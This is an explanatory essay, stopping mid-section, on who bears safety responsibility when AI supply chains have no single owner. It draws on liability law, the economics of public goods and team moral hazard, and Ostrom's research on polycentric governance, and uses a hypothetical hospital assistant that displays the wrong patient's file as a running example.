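# Who is responsible for safety when AI infrastructure has no single owner

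## What does it mean for AI infrastructure to have no single owner?

Federated AI infrastructure consists of models, data, tools and computing that have no common owner. Independent organisations run them, and shared protocols or agreements connect them. For example, a bank's customer chatbot might use a language model released by one company, machines rented from a cloud firm and a database connector maintained by a group of programmers. None of these four parties can give orders to the others. Each part under separate control is a component. Parties that supply components are upstream, and parties that build on or use them are downstream, though many organisations are both.

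In an ordinary purchase, such as a carmaker buying brakes, the buyer writes the specification, inspects the parts and sells the finished product under its own name. The supplier has no further role in the product. Software vendors used to work in roughly this way, fitting outside components into one finished product. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) argues that they often no longer do. The supplier of an AI service keeps the component on its own machines and continues to change it, so the product depends from day to day on what several organisations are doing. Even a home thermostat may use data from a national weather service, which takes readings from thermometers that belong to someone else.

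The boundary is blurry. A large firm that can negotiate, audit and end its contracts is similar to the carmaker, while a small firm that downloads a free model and attaches a free tool to it is not. A fair test is whether anyone has the authority to order changes to every component.

Federated learning is one form of federated infrastructure, but a system can be federated without any joint training. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together while each keeps its data on its own systems. Some projects also use secure aggregation, which hides each participant's individual contribution.

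### The layers and who controls them

In a study of AI markets for the Bank for International Settlements, Gambacorta and Shreeti (2025) identify five layers: hardware, cloud infrastructure, training data, foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) and applications. For questions of safety, it helps to merge hardware and cloud infrastructure and add a layer for tools and protocols, because AI assistants use these to look things up and take actions.

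| Layer | What it contributes | Who typically controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | Chips, data centres, cloud servers | Chip makers and a few large cloud firms |
| Data | Material for training, or for looking up while the system runs | Online platforms, data and labelling firms, public bodies, the user's own organisation |
| Model | The trained system that produces the output | Its developer; with an open-weight model, anyone who holds a copy |
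| Tools | Programs that fetch a record, run a search or send a message | Software firms, in-house teams, volunteers |
| Protocol | Common rules by which applications and tools exchange requests | A steward maintains the text; each organisation controls its own implementation |
| Application | The screen, the instructions to the model, the permissions | The deployer, meaning the organisation that puts the system to use, or a contractor |

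An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its numerical parameters, so that others can run and alter it. A steward maintains a shared protocol or open-source project without owning the systems that people build on it.

A single row can include several controllers. Sheh and Geappen (2025), in *Identifying the Supply Chain of AI for Trustworthiness and Risk Management*, therefore ask who created, hosts and uses each component, and also who set it up if it is software or infrastructure. For instance, a very large image collection may be only a list of links. The people who compiled the list do not store the pictures, and the operators of the websites that do may not know the pictures are part of a dataset. One company can also fill several rows. According to Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*, researchers at the Bank for International Settlements found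 large US technology firms, including Nvidia and Apple, operating in every layer they examined.

### A hospital and its assistant

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives its doctors an assistant that answers questions about patients. One firm released the open-weight model it runs on, a second adapted the model to medical language, and a third hosts the adapted version on its servers. The assistant reads patient files by calling a records tool through a shared protocol, and volunteers write and maintain that tool. A doctor asks for the latest notes on a patient, and the assistant displays the file of a different patient with the same surname.

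| Party | What it controlled | What it did not control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | The original model, its documentation and licence | Copies of the model after release |
| Adapting firm | The medical training data and the adapted model | Which tools the hospital connected |
| Hosting firm | The servers, and the logs of requests to the model | The model's training; the patient files |
| Volunteers | The tool's published code, including how it matches a name to a file | Which version the hospital installed, and how much the tool could open |
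| Protocol steward | The text of the protocol | Whether anyone followed its advice |
| Hospital | The files, the staff accounts, the tool's permissions, the decision to deploy | The design of the model, the tool and the protocol |

The disclosure has several possible explanations. The tool may have returned the nearest match when it found no exact one. The model may have passed on the surname without the date of birth. The hospital may have given the tool access to every file in the building when the doctor needed only those from one ward. Each component may also have worked as its makers intended, and the facts so far do not establish who was at fault.

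The set-up is plausible. Sheh and Geappen discuss a hospital chatbot of their own, in which the software silently switches to a general model whenever the medical one is unavailable. A hospital could demand a visible warning of the switch, but only if it knew that there were two models.

### Control, responsibility, accountability, liability

People who ask who was "responsible" for such an event tend to mean four different things. Practical control is the ability to change or stop a component. Responsibility, in the sense that matters for planning, is a duty, assigned in advance, to carry out a safety control. A safety control is any measure that prevents, detects or limits harm, such as a permission check or a log. Accountability means having to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm.

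The literature uses "responsibility" and "accountability" inconsistently. Thompson (2014), in *Responsibility for Failures of Government*, uses "responsibility" for having contributed to an outcome and "accountability" for having to answer for it. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) separates forward-looking responsibility, which is about identifying who is in charge, from backward-looking responsibility, which is about identifying and punishing misconduct. The definition of accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum comes from the political scientist Mark Bovens. The forum can be a court, but Cooper, Laufer and colleagues (2022), in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society*, also allow for journalists, professional societies and advocates for the people harmed.

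A party can have any of the four without the others. The hosting firm could shut the assistant down immediately, but it has no duty to watch for misdirected files unless its contract or the law requires it. The hospital may have a duty to assess the risks of a model whose training it cannot inspect. The volunteers may owe nobody any money, but they answer to their users, who can complain in public and abandon the tool. A party that did nothing wrong can also be liable. Cooper and colleagues note that a society may hold someone liable because of their wealth or their position in a hierarchy.

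Software vendors have long kept control of their products without accepting liability for them. *Accountability in a computerized society* (Nissenbaum, 1996) lists "ownership without liability" among four barriers to accountability, because vendors claimed full property rights in their programs but denied any blame for what the programs did. Cobbe and colleagues find that AI service providers do much the same by contract, reserving the right to change or withdraw a service at will while disclaiming legal accountability for what happens through its use.

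### The problem of many hands

Nissenbaum took another of her barriers from political theory. Thompson (1980) had described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible. Thompson thought that blaming whoever is at the top, or the institution as a whole, distorts the idea of responsibility. Nissenbaum saw the same difficulty in software, where no one person makes all the decisions, separate teams write separate modules, and programs depend on other programs and on hardware. Cooper and colleagues, including Nissenbaum, add that machine learning makes the problem recursive, because the ready-made model a team starts from is already the product of many hands.

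When AI infrastructure has no single owner, responsibility for harm can be hard to assign for two reasons. First, an investigator may be unable to find out which component failed. Cooper and colleagues regard this kind of tracing as a technical challenge that engineers can address, and better records would help. Second, even an investigator who knows everything that happened may find no single act that accounts for the harm. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points to risks that arise only when components from different suppliers interact, and that can't be seen until the system is in use. It concludes that assigning responsibility for the whole system to one member of the supply chain is incoherent, and proposes dividing it by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm.

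Thompson thinks that people give up on individual responsibility too early. *Designing Responsibility* (2017) holds people responsible if their act or omission helped cause the outcome and neither ignorance nor compulsion excuses it. The excuse "if I hadn't done it, someone else would have" fails because every participant could use it, which would leave nobody responsible. Ignorance also fails as an excuse if a competent official should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely. Whether we can identify who is responsible also depends on how we describe the outcome. It may be impossible to name a person who caused the environmental damage of the 2010 Gulf of Mexico oil spill, but easier to name those who skipped the usual precautions in drilling the well. Similarly, there may be no single person who caused the disclosure at the hospital, but one person did decide which files the tool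 could open.

This helps an inquiry considerably, though Thompson concedes that the separate shares of blame may still add up to less than the harm. Thompson proposes appointing overseers beforehand, with a duty to watch the structure and have its defects repaired, so that everyone knows whom to blame next time. A government or a company can appoint such overseers, but nobody has the authority to appoint one for the whole of a federated infrastructure, so the remedy does not transfer easily.

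When something goes wrong, companies in an AI supply chain tend to blame each other. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a downstream firm that blames a change in the supplier's model, and a supplier that blames the way the firm integrated the model. Both explanations are plausible because there are few records across the chain.

### The accountability horizon

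Assigning duties is harder still when the parties do not know of one another. An organisation generally knows whom it deals with directly, and perhaps whom those parties deal with in turn, but beyond that it may not be able to tell who is involved or where data goes. Cobbe and colleagues call this limit the organisation's "accountability horizon". The hospital knows its hosting firm and has probably heard of the original model, but it is unlikely to know who labelled the model's training data or what third-party code the volunteers' tool relies on.

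The model's developer has no better view of the chain and may never learn that the hospital exists. The chain can also change from one request to the next, in which case nobody can list the participants until the request has been handled. For example, a program that detects a face in a video may pass the image to a separate recognition service, which has its own suppliers, and then to a third system that raises an alarm.

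Risk assessment is affected most, because it requires knowledge of both how the technology was made and how people use it. Different organisations hold this knowledge, and in many cases none has enough of both to assess the risks properly. Suppliers also don't know which records to keep if they don't know who might later demand an explanation. Cobbe and colleagues suggest tracking data as it moves between organisations and having providers check who their customers are, but customer checks let a provider see only a step or two further along the supply chain. Provenance, a checkable record of where a component came from and who changed it, would cover more of the chain if every party kept one. This argument is based on how such services work; Cobbe and colleagues did not measure how much of the chain real organisations can see.

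### What a map from public documents shows

A much larger attempt to draw the network from outside, *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026), appeared in November 2026. It began with 36 developers of large models. For each developer and each month since November 2022, the team's software searched Google for the developer's name paired with words such as "partnership", "investment" and "licensing", and downloaded the pages it could reach. A language model then extracted every pair of organisations that a page connected, along with the type of tie and the supporting passage. The resulting dataset covers more than 13,000 documents and about 9,700 organisations, or 4,520 organisations after stricter filtering of names that rarely appear.

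To test the extraction, the researchers checked 50 ties by hand. Forty-five were right in every field, four had sources that the researchers could not check, and one recorded a completed arrangement as a proposal. This suggests that the ties in the map are mostly accurate, but it doesn't measure how many are missing. The map leaves out confidential contracts and most pages behind paywalls, the searches were in English, and coverage thins with distance from the 36 starting names. Press releases also exaggerate, and about 80% of the ties in the filtered network rest on a single document.

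Where documents exist, the map can show an outsider what lies past the first step. For example, it records that ByteDance used OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft's cloud business. But searches for deals are more likely to find relationships that somebody wanted to announce. A hospital that downloads a free tool signs no deal, and volunteers rarely announce their work publicly, so these searches would probably find little about the invented hospital's system.

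The map also shows that ties are unevenly distributed. Among 3,677 companies with established ties to one another, the best-connected tenth account for about 80% of the ties, and nearly 86% in chips and computing. Google, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic have the most connections overall. These figures count documented ties, not market shares, and the search started from 36 large developers, so it was likely to find a great deal about them. Cen and colleagues nevertheless expect that weighting companies by revenue would show greater concentration.

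Power can be unequal even when infrastructure has no single owner. Cobbe and colleagues trace the imbalance to dependence. A big provider loses little when one customer leaves, but the customer's whole product may stop working without the provider, so the provider can dictate terms. A party that can refuse access to something others need is a gatekeeper, and it can enforce a safety rule on a system it does not own. The hospital's hosting firm has some of this power, since it could decline to run any assistant that keeps no log of the files it opens. The volunteers, whose code matches names to files, cannot make the hospital install an update.

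## Why does safety work go undone when its benefits are shared?

An organisation may know how to make its component safer, have full authority to do so, and still find that the work isn't worth paying for. Suppose that three organisations run an AI system together and split all losses equally. Each could spend 40 on a check of its own component, and each check would cut the group's expected losses by 90. An organisation that does its check spends 40 to save 30, its third of the 90, so it ends up 10 worse off whatever the other two do. As a result, none of them does the check, although each check would leave the group as a whole 50 better off.

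Economists call this free riding on a public good, a benefit that people enjoy whether or not they contributed to it. Internet providers face this problem with source address validation, which blocks traffic with forged sender addresses but mostly protects other networks. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds the same problem among companies developing the most advanced AI. One careless developer could devastate the whole industry, so its competitors would bear much of the harm.

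The problem changes if the three checks work only as a set, because an intruder needs just one way in. All three together remove a loss of 270, but any two remove nothing. Each organisation now saves 90 by spending 40 if both of the others act, and wastes the 40 if either doesn't. The situation is stable whether all three act or none do, because no organisation can gain by changing its choice alone.

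This is a coordination problem, and a published standard can solve it without fines by setting out what each organisation can expect of the others, provided they believe it. In the example, acting makes sense for an organisation only if the chance that both of the others will act is above four in nine, which means being about 67% sure of each. With ten organisations, each still standing to lose 90, the required confidence in each of the others rises to 91%.

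| How the checks combine | What one organisation gains by acting | Stable outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Each check removes 90 | −10 in every case | Nobody acts |
| All three together remove 270 | 50 if both others act, otherwise −40 | All act, or nobody does |
| Any one check removes the whole 270 | 50 if nobody else acts, otherwise −40 | Exactly one acts |

### Sum, weakest link and best shot

*System Reliability and Free Riding*, by the economist Hal Varian (2004), generalizes these three cases. Party *i* puts in effort *x*, which costs it *c* per unit, and receives a value *v* if the system works. The chance that the system works is P(F), where F is the sum of everyone's efforts, the lowest effort or the highest, depending on the case. P(F) rises with F, but by less and less. The party's expected payoff is P(F)·*v* − *c*·*x*. Varian compares the three cases to a city wall whose strength depends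 on all its builders together, a wall that is only as good as its lowest point, and a set of walls of which only the tallest matters.

Each party adds effort until the last unit brings it no more than the unit costs, so a party with a high ratio of benefit to cost (*v*/*c*) wants a more reliable system than the others do. Who ends up doing the work depends on F:

- **Sum of efforts.** The party with the highest ratio does everything and the rest free ride. It does too little, because it ignores what failure costs the others. It may also be the wrong party for the job, since the one that cares most about reliability isn't always the one that can provide it most cheaply.
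- **Lowest effort (weakest link).** Everyone works, but no harder than the party with the lowest ratio, because any extra effort is wasted. Many lower levels of effort are stable too, including none at all.
- **Highest effort (best shot).** One party does everything, and Varian expects it to be the one with the highest ratio. If two parties are closely matched it could be either, since neither gains by duplicating the other's work.

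If the parties' costs vary at random, adding parties makes a sum-of-efforts system more reliable, because it raises the chance that at least one has low costs. It makes a weakest-link system less reliable, because it also raises the chance that at least one has high costs. A long AI supply chain in which every component must be sound is a weakest-link system.

When any one organisation could do a safety check, adding more organisations can make it less likely that the check gets done. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) shows that a system with more backups can be less reliable because of free riding. In the last row of the table, suppose that each organisation stands to lose 90 if nobody does the check, one check is enough, and nobody knows who will do it. If each acts at random, with the probability that leaves the others indifferent between doing the check and skipping it, the chance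 that nobody does it is about 20% with two organisations and about 30% with three.

Varian's three cases come from Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983). Hirshleifer found that people underprovide a public good less severely under the weakest-link rule than under the ordinary sum, and more severely under best shot. The weakest-link result might explain why people are so unselfish in disasters, when everyone's survival may depend on each person doing their duty.

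Laboratory evidence is consistent with this. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. But their subjects moved in turn, and Varian shows that taking turns removes the bad weakest-link outcomes, because the first party knows the second will match its effort. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about parties who must act without seeing what the others have done.

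### When the upstream party moves first

When safety depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, a party that moves first can do very little and leave the rest to whoever comes next. In Varian's model, the result is never more reliable than if both parties had moved at once. AI supply chains also work in sequence, since a developer finishes a model before anyone adapts it.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) studies a developer of a general model and a specialist who adapts it and shares the revenue. It finds that a weak safety rule for the specialist alone can make the product less safe. Suppose that with no rule the developer would bring safety to 1.0 and the specialist would add 0.5. A regulator then requires the specialist to bring the product to at least 1.2. Because the specialist must now make up any shortfall, the developer can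 cut its own safety work as far as it can while keeping the specialist in business. The product ends up at 1.2 instead of 1.5. In the paper's numerical example with three specialists, a minimum for specialists alone lowered safety for two of them, and adding a minimum for the developer prevented this.

The effect does not appear in a later model from *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026). This model has one upstream provider and several downstream firms competing for customers. A minimum safety level for either side raises investment in safety, although a strict one cuts profits and might drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to simplifications in the earlier model, such as its cost function and the absence of downstream competition.

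The provider may still invest too little. It pays for safety training before it negotiates its fees. The training lowers accident costs for every customer, but the provider recovers only part of that benefit through the fees. The downstream firms tend to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profits. Neither paper tests its model against data on real firms, and Tsoy's covers only lesser errors such as toxic replies or unqualified advice, not catastrophes. Because the backfiring result is disputed, the safer conclusion is the one the models share, that an upstream party that bears no accident costs may do too little to make the system safe.

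### Why a cleverer split doesn't help

Dividing their losses differently may not solve the problem for the three organisations in the first example. Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, proved that for a wide class of teams, no sharing rule makes it worthwhile for every member to put in the efficient amount of effort. Border (2004), in *Moral hazard in teams*, sets out the assumptions in full. The team has at least two members, who can observe the joint result but not one another's efforts. Each cares only about money and the burden of their own effort, and values every unit of money equally. More effort always improves the result, with diminishing returns, and the best outcome needs some effort from everyone. Finally, the members must share out exactly what the team produces, however well or badly it does.

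In the example, an organisation will skip its check unless the rule makes it lose at least 40 when a check is missing. Nobody can tell who skipped the check, so all three organisations must lose at least 40 each, or 120 in total. But a missing check costs the group only 90, so dividing that loss among them cannot make each one lose 40.

If a check cost 25, the total would be 75 and an equal split would work. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that members can vary their effort by tiny amounts. At the efficient level, the last bit of effort costs as much as it saves the group. Deterring all three members from skipping it takes three times the money that skipping it would lose. The theorem does not cover the weakest-link case, because there one member's extra effort achieves nothing by itself, and an equal split can sustain full effort.

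Holmstrom's solution is to give up the exact split. An outsider could charge each of the three organisations an extra 15 for every missing check. Skipping a check would then cost an organisation 45, so all three would do their checks and the outsider would collect nothing. Holmstrom thought this gave firms with separate owners an advantage over partnerships. Federated AI infrastructure has no owner to impose the charge, but a regulator or a gatekeeper might do so.

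Two other ways around the problem relax its assumptions. *Information Sharing and Moral Hazard in Teams* (2017) notes that partners who deal with each other repeatedly can keep working at full effort through bonuses that nobody has to enforce. *How to share it out* (2017) shows that an exact split can work if the members can base it on a reasonably accurate ranking of their efforts. Both are more promising for a few firms with long-standing contracts than for organisations beyond one another's accountability horizon.

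### Making the careless party pay

If a court can find out who skipped a check, it can charge that party for the whole loss. In the first example, a party that skipped the check would owe 90, while the check costs 40, so everyone would do the check.

When harms interact, it is harder to say how much each party caused. Kornhauser and Revesz (1998), in *Joint Tortfeasors*, imagine two firms dumping waste in one landfill, where each additional unit does more damage than the one before. If the damage is the square of the number of units and each firm dumps one, the damage is 4 and each pays 2. If one firm then dumps a second unit, the damage rises to 9 and that firm's two-thirds share is 6. Its bill has risen by 4 while the damage has risen by 5, and the other firm pays the difference. Strict liability, which makes parties pay whether or not they were at fault, therefore leads to too much dumping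 when firms split the bill in proportion to what they dump.

Charging each firm for the damage it added would correct this, but the payments would exceed the harm. If each firm contributed one unit, each would owe 3, making a total of 6 for damage of 4. The payments would fall short of the harm if three checks worked only as a set and two organisations skipped theirs. Neither organisation would owe anything, because the other's omission would have been enough to make the checks fail. This is close to the excuse Thompson rejected, that someone else would have done it anyway.

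Negligence rules avoid these difficulties by making only the parties that failed to take due care pay damages. Under a well-known test from the American judge Learned Hand, a party is negligent if it skipped a precaution that would have cost less than the expected harm it prevented. Here a check costs 40 and prevents an expected harm of 90, so skipping it is negligent. Landes and Posner (1980) concluded in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* that such a rule produces efficient care however the negligent parties divide the damages.

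The logic of a proof in *Economic Efficiency of Liability Rules for Joint Torts With Uncertainty* (Golding, 1982) carries over to the three organisations. If two of them do their checks, the third would owe the full 90 by skipping, so it would do better to spend the 40. If all three skip, they owe 270 between them, so at least one must owe 90 or more and would also do better to spend the 40. The only stable outcome is therefore that all three take care.

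The result depends on a single careless party paying for all the harm that its care would have prevented. Kornhauser and Revesz show that it fails under non-joint liability, where each defendant owes only its own share. A lone organisation that skipped its check would then owe perhaps a third of the 90, or 30, so its incentive to do the check would be no stronger than before. Joint and several liability solves this problem by letting the victim recover everything from any one of the liable parties.

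A well-designed negligence rule does not stop people from doing things that aren't worth the risk. Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) give the example of an activity worth 100 to the person doing it, with precautions that cost 80 and remaining accident losses of 30. The total cost of 110 exceeds the benefit, but someone who takes due care is not liable for the accidents, so they keep a profit of 20 while the victim bears the loss of 30.

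### When a party can't pay or nobody can see what it did

Golding points out that a manufacturer knows far better than a court what it would cost to make a particular car safer, whereas Landes and Posner assumed that courts know everything relevant. An AI developer probably has much the same advantage over a court. If the court sets a low standard of care, parties that could cheaply do more will stop there. If it sets a high one, parties with high costs may prefer to be negligent and pay damages. Golding finds that courts can do better in such cases by basing each party's share of the damages on how careless it was, so that even a party below the standard gains by taking more care.

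Sometimes the court can't identify the careless party. An organisation that expects to pay 90 if caught will spend 40 on a check only if the chance of being caught is above 44%. Schäfer and Schönenberger explain that courts can compensate by raising the damages, for example by doubling them if only half of the victims sue. Higher damages work only if the defendant can pay them.

Liability does not deter a party with no money, and that party's carelessness can spread to others. Suppose a group of volunteers has no assets and a small firm has assets of 100. Each is strictly liable if it skips a safety check, and each skipped check causes a loss of 90. The volunteers skip theirs. Under joint and several liability, the firm owes 90 for their omission even if it spends 40 on its own check, so it loses everything whether or not it does the check and has no reason to do it. Under non-joint liability,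 the firm would owe nothing for the volunteers' omission, and doing its own check would save it 50.

Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect. With a richer firm, the ranking of the two rules can reverse, so neither is better in all cases. In the landfill example, a firm that must pay the whole cost, and can afford to, dumps less to make up for its penniless neighbour.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that any party that a liability rule doesn't cover will tend to invest too little in prevention. This is a serious weakness because many AI supply chains include volunteers or small firms. In the paper's example, a human supervisor who approves an AI agent's last step can be held liable, but the designer of the memory system that caused the error cannot.

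### The cheapest cost avoider

In 1970 the legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed that when any one of several parties could have prevented an accident, the court should place the loss on the party that could have done so most cheaply, even if it is the victim. This party is called the cheapest cost avoider. If the parties could bargain freely beforehand, they would pay it to prevent the accident, but bargaining is usually too expensive, so the court has to assign the loss instead.

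Varian's model supports holding one party liable for all losses when safety depends on everyone's combined effort, because the party with the lowest costs should then do all the work. That rule fails when safety depends on whoever does the least, because everyone then has to act. Varian recommends a negligence rule for that case. Full compensation can also make victims careless. A hospital that could recover every loss from its suppliers would have little financial reason to restrict which files its AI assistant can open.

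"Cheapest" can also mean several things. *Sharing Residual Liability* (Carbonara, Guerra and Parisi, 2016) divides the idea into six parts, including who creates the least risk, who can cut back the activity at the lowest cost and who can best bear a loss. Because these may be different parties, the paper argues for sometimes splitting the losses that remain when everyone has taken due care. Unlike a split among careless parties, this need not weaken anyone's incentive to be careful.

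The volunteers could probably prevent the hospital assistant from displaying the wrong patient's file again more cheaply than anyone else could, by making their tool reject inexact matches. But they could not pay damages, so making them liable might only persuade them to abandon the tool. The hospital can pay, and if it were liable, it could fund the change itself. However, every other hospital that uses the tool would also benefit, and each would rather someone else paid.

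## What does the theory of polycentric governance say about accountability?

The theory of polycentric governance began as a defence of cities that had many local governments. In the 1950s, a US metropolitan region could contain dozens of towns, counties and special districts (bodies that each run one service, such as water), with no government in charge of the whole region. Reformers thought this was chaotic and wasteful, and wanted to merge the governments into one. *The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas* (Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren, 1961) challenged the assumption that having many governments is a defect.

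They called a region polycentric if it had "many centers of decision making" that were formally independent. These centres might ignore one another, or they might compete, sign contracts, cooperate and take disputes to a common authority. The more they interacted in these ways, the more they would behave like a single system. Only observation could show how much the centres in a particular city interacted. Later work often makes interaction part of the definition. For example, *Empirical research on polycentric governance* (Baldwin, Thiel and colleagues, 2023) requires that the centres be interdependent.

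Polycentric order therefore differs from mere fragmentation because the centres take account of one another and can settle their disputes. In the earlier example of the hospital assistant, only some of the parties meet these conditions. The hospital and its hosting firm negotiate a contract and can take each other to court. The volunteers who maintain the records tool may read the hospital's complaints, but they have no agreement with it and no procedure for deciding who is right. The model's developer has never heard of the hospital, so it cannot take the hospital into account.

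In *Polycentricity* (1972), Vincent Ostrom, who co-wrote the 1961 article, lists three conditions a polycentric system must meet to work efficiently. Each unit of government should match the scale of the problem it deals with, units should cooperate where they would all benefit, and there must be some arrangement for resolving conflicts among them. Ostrom also conceded that the 1961 article had neglected the general rules within which independent centres adjust to one another. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made such rules part of the definition of a polycentric order.

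Enforcing rules requires someone who can impose sanctions. In what Ostrom calls a monocentric system, a single office has the final say in making, enforcing and changing the law. In a polycentric system, several officials have limited powers over the law and are subject to it themselves. A mayor can direct the police, for example, but a court can overrule the mayor. In this theory, accountability comes from officials checking one another under shared rules, so independence alone is not enough. American towns already shared courts and a constitution, but the parties in an AI supply chain may be in different countries and have no contract with one another, so they may not have any rules or courts in common.

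Early research on American cities suggested that residents could also discipline their governments directly. Small and medium-sized cities found it easier than large ones to monitor performance and costs. Dissatisfied residents could move to another town. A town could also buy a service from a larger producer and change the contract if the service was poor, which a neighbourhood inside a big city could not do. These pressures work only if people can judge the service and are able to leave. A hospital would find it much harder to judge whether its AI assistant's model is safe than whether the assistant is slow.

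### What the police studies found

In the 1970s the political scientist Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, tested the reformers' case for mergers by studying police departments. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes how the researchers matched small towns that had their own police with similar neighbourhoods served by a big-city department, then asked residents of both about crime and the police.

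The research began in Indianapolis, where it compared three independent towns with adjacent neighbourhoods that had similar housing and incomes. The towns had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 officers each, while the neighbourhoods were policed by a city force of more than 1,100 officers. The large department did no better on any indicator. The residents it served were more often victims of crime, and they reported slower responses and less follow-up. The cost comparison was inconclusive because the towns spent more for a better service, about $12.76 per resident compared with an estimated $10.72 in the matched neighbourhoods.

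Studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville had similar results on the quality of service. Police stopped residents at nearly the same rate in each set of matched neighbourhoods, so leniency probably does not explain the small departments' popularity. In the Chicago area, the researchers compared two poor, black villages with three similar neighbourhoods inside the city. The Chicago police spent about 14 times as much per resident, but the people they served were no more likely to report good experiences.

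The 1972 St. Louis study was larger, covering 44 neighbourhoods, and its results were less clear-cut. The table gives the percentage of neighbourhoods that did better than the average on each measure.

| Measure | Up to 10 officers (9 neighbourhoods) | 11 to 76 officers (24) | 436 or 2,200 officers (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer residents were victims of crime | 78 | 42 | 45 |
| More residents received help from the police | 33 | 67 | 36 |
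| More residents said police respond very rapidly | 33 | 79 | 9 |
| More residents rated the police as outstanding | 44 | 67 | 9 |
| Fewer residents knew someone the police had mistreated | 44 | 46 | 63 |

Medium-sized departments did best on several measures, and large ones did best on mistreatment. Small departments cost the least, at $7.20 to $20.56 per resident, compared with $19.29 to $52.17 for large ones.

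This is good evidence against the claim that one big department must serve people better, but weaker evidence about accountability. Matching cannot remove every difference between a town and a city neighbourhood, and people partly choose where to live. Whitaker and colleagues hypothesised that small-town residents had easier access to the people who ran the police, but also that small departments put more officers on patrol and lost less information between layers of management. The surveys could not separate these explanations.

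The findings favour small organisations only for some tasks. In a survey of 80 metropolitan areas, Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues found that policing was more efficient where many departments ran their own patrols but only a few organisations provided radio communication and laboratory analysis. Ostrom (1976) explains in *Police Consolidation and Economies-of-Scale* that a crime laboratory needs expensive equipment, so each test costs less when many departments share it, while a patrol consists mostly of officers' time and depends on residents' cooperation. By the same reasoning, a hospital should set its own assistant's permissions, because it knows which doctor needs which files, but it would make little sense for every hospital to test the same model from scratch.

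Ostrom also argued that when there is only one police agency, complaints about corruption may be ignored because the people who receive them are corrupt themselves. With several agencies, an outside one can investigate. Ostrom noted that some of the worst corruption had occurred in the largest and most professional departments, though the paper contains no systematic comparison.

The Indiana research seemed to support community policing, in which officers work closely with local residents, and American departments adopted it widely. But later studies found it generally ineffective and often unsustainable, according to Boettke, Lemke and Palagashvili (2016) in *Re-Evaluating Community Policing in a Polycentric System*. They attribute this to strategic behavior among federal, state and local agencies, and do not conclude that Ostrom's findings were wrong. A police department can adopt the methods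 of a small-town force and still focus more on other agencies than on its residents.

### Eight principles for shared resources

Elinor Ostrom's best-known work concerns common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests and irrigation systems. It is hard to keep people out of such a resource, and whatever one person takes is unavailable to others. The biologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders who share an open pasture will ruin it. Many readers concluded that only a government or a private owner could prevent this.

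Ostrom's team screened more than 500 case studies and found 44 groups of fishers and 47 irrigation systems described in enough detail to compare. Thirty-three of the 44 fishing groups had worked out informal rules about who could fish where and how. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Ostrom hoped to discover which specific rules led to success, but the rules varied too much from place to place, with 27 kinds just for deciding who could use a resource.

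She looked instead for broader features that long-lasting arrangements had and failed ones lacked, and published them in 1990 as eight "design principles". Three concern the rules themselves. The rules should suit local conditions and require people to contribute in proportion to what they gain, most of the people affected should have a say in changing them, and the government should recognise the users' right to make them. The other five directly concern accountability.

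| Principle | Among fishers or farmers | Among people who share an AI component |
|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | Everyone knows who may use the resource and where it ends | A list of who runs the component and in which version, and agreement on which parts of the system the rules cover |
| Monitoring | The monitors are users or answer to users, and they check both people's conduct and the state of the resource | Records of how each organisation uses the component, and inspectors who answer to the users |
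| Graduated sanctions | A first offence brings a small penalty, and repeated offences bring larger ones | Steps between a private warning and expulsion, such as a public notice or a temporary loss of access |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally | Someone who can decide soon after an incident whether the tool or its set-up was at fault, at a price volunteers can afford |
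| Nesting | Small groups handle local matters, and larger bodies handle those that cross boundaries | Each organisation checks its own permissions, and a joint body deals with faults that affect every user |

The principle of graduated sanctions conflicts with a popular idea in game theory, that people keep cooperating because a single violation would end cooperation for good. Ostrom's team found no group of resource users that behaved this way. Such a severe penalty would hurt everybody, including those who kept the rules. A software project whose only sanction is a ban has a similar problem, because its maintainers will hesitate to ban an important contributor over a missed security check.

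Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás (2010) reviewed about a hundred studies that tested the principles on other cases. Roughly two-thirds supported them, finding that robust arrangements had most of these features and failed ones did not. Some of the studies that didn't support them interpreted the principles very rigidly. The reviewers also split three principles in two, for example separating the boundary around the users from the boundary around the resource.

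Two-thirds is a respectable share, but it comes from published case studies, which are not a random sample of the world's fisheries. The principles also describe arrangements that have already lasted. Ostrom did not think the fishers and farmers had these principles in mind, and later regretted calling them "design" principles because the word confused readers. A group that adopts all eight may still fail, especially if its members have no history of dealing with one another.

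### Answering to several audiences

Most fishing groups answer to their own members, but a body that sets standards for a whole industry has to satisfy many more people. The legal scholar Julia Black examines this problem in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008). She focuses on regulation shared among states, companies, professional bodies and campaign groups, often across borders. Many of these regulators have no legal mandate, so their authority depends on whether others accept it.

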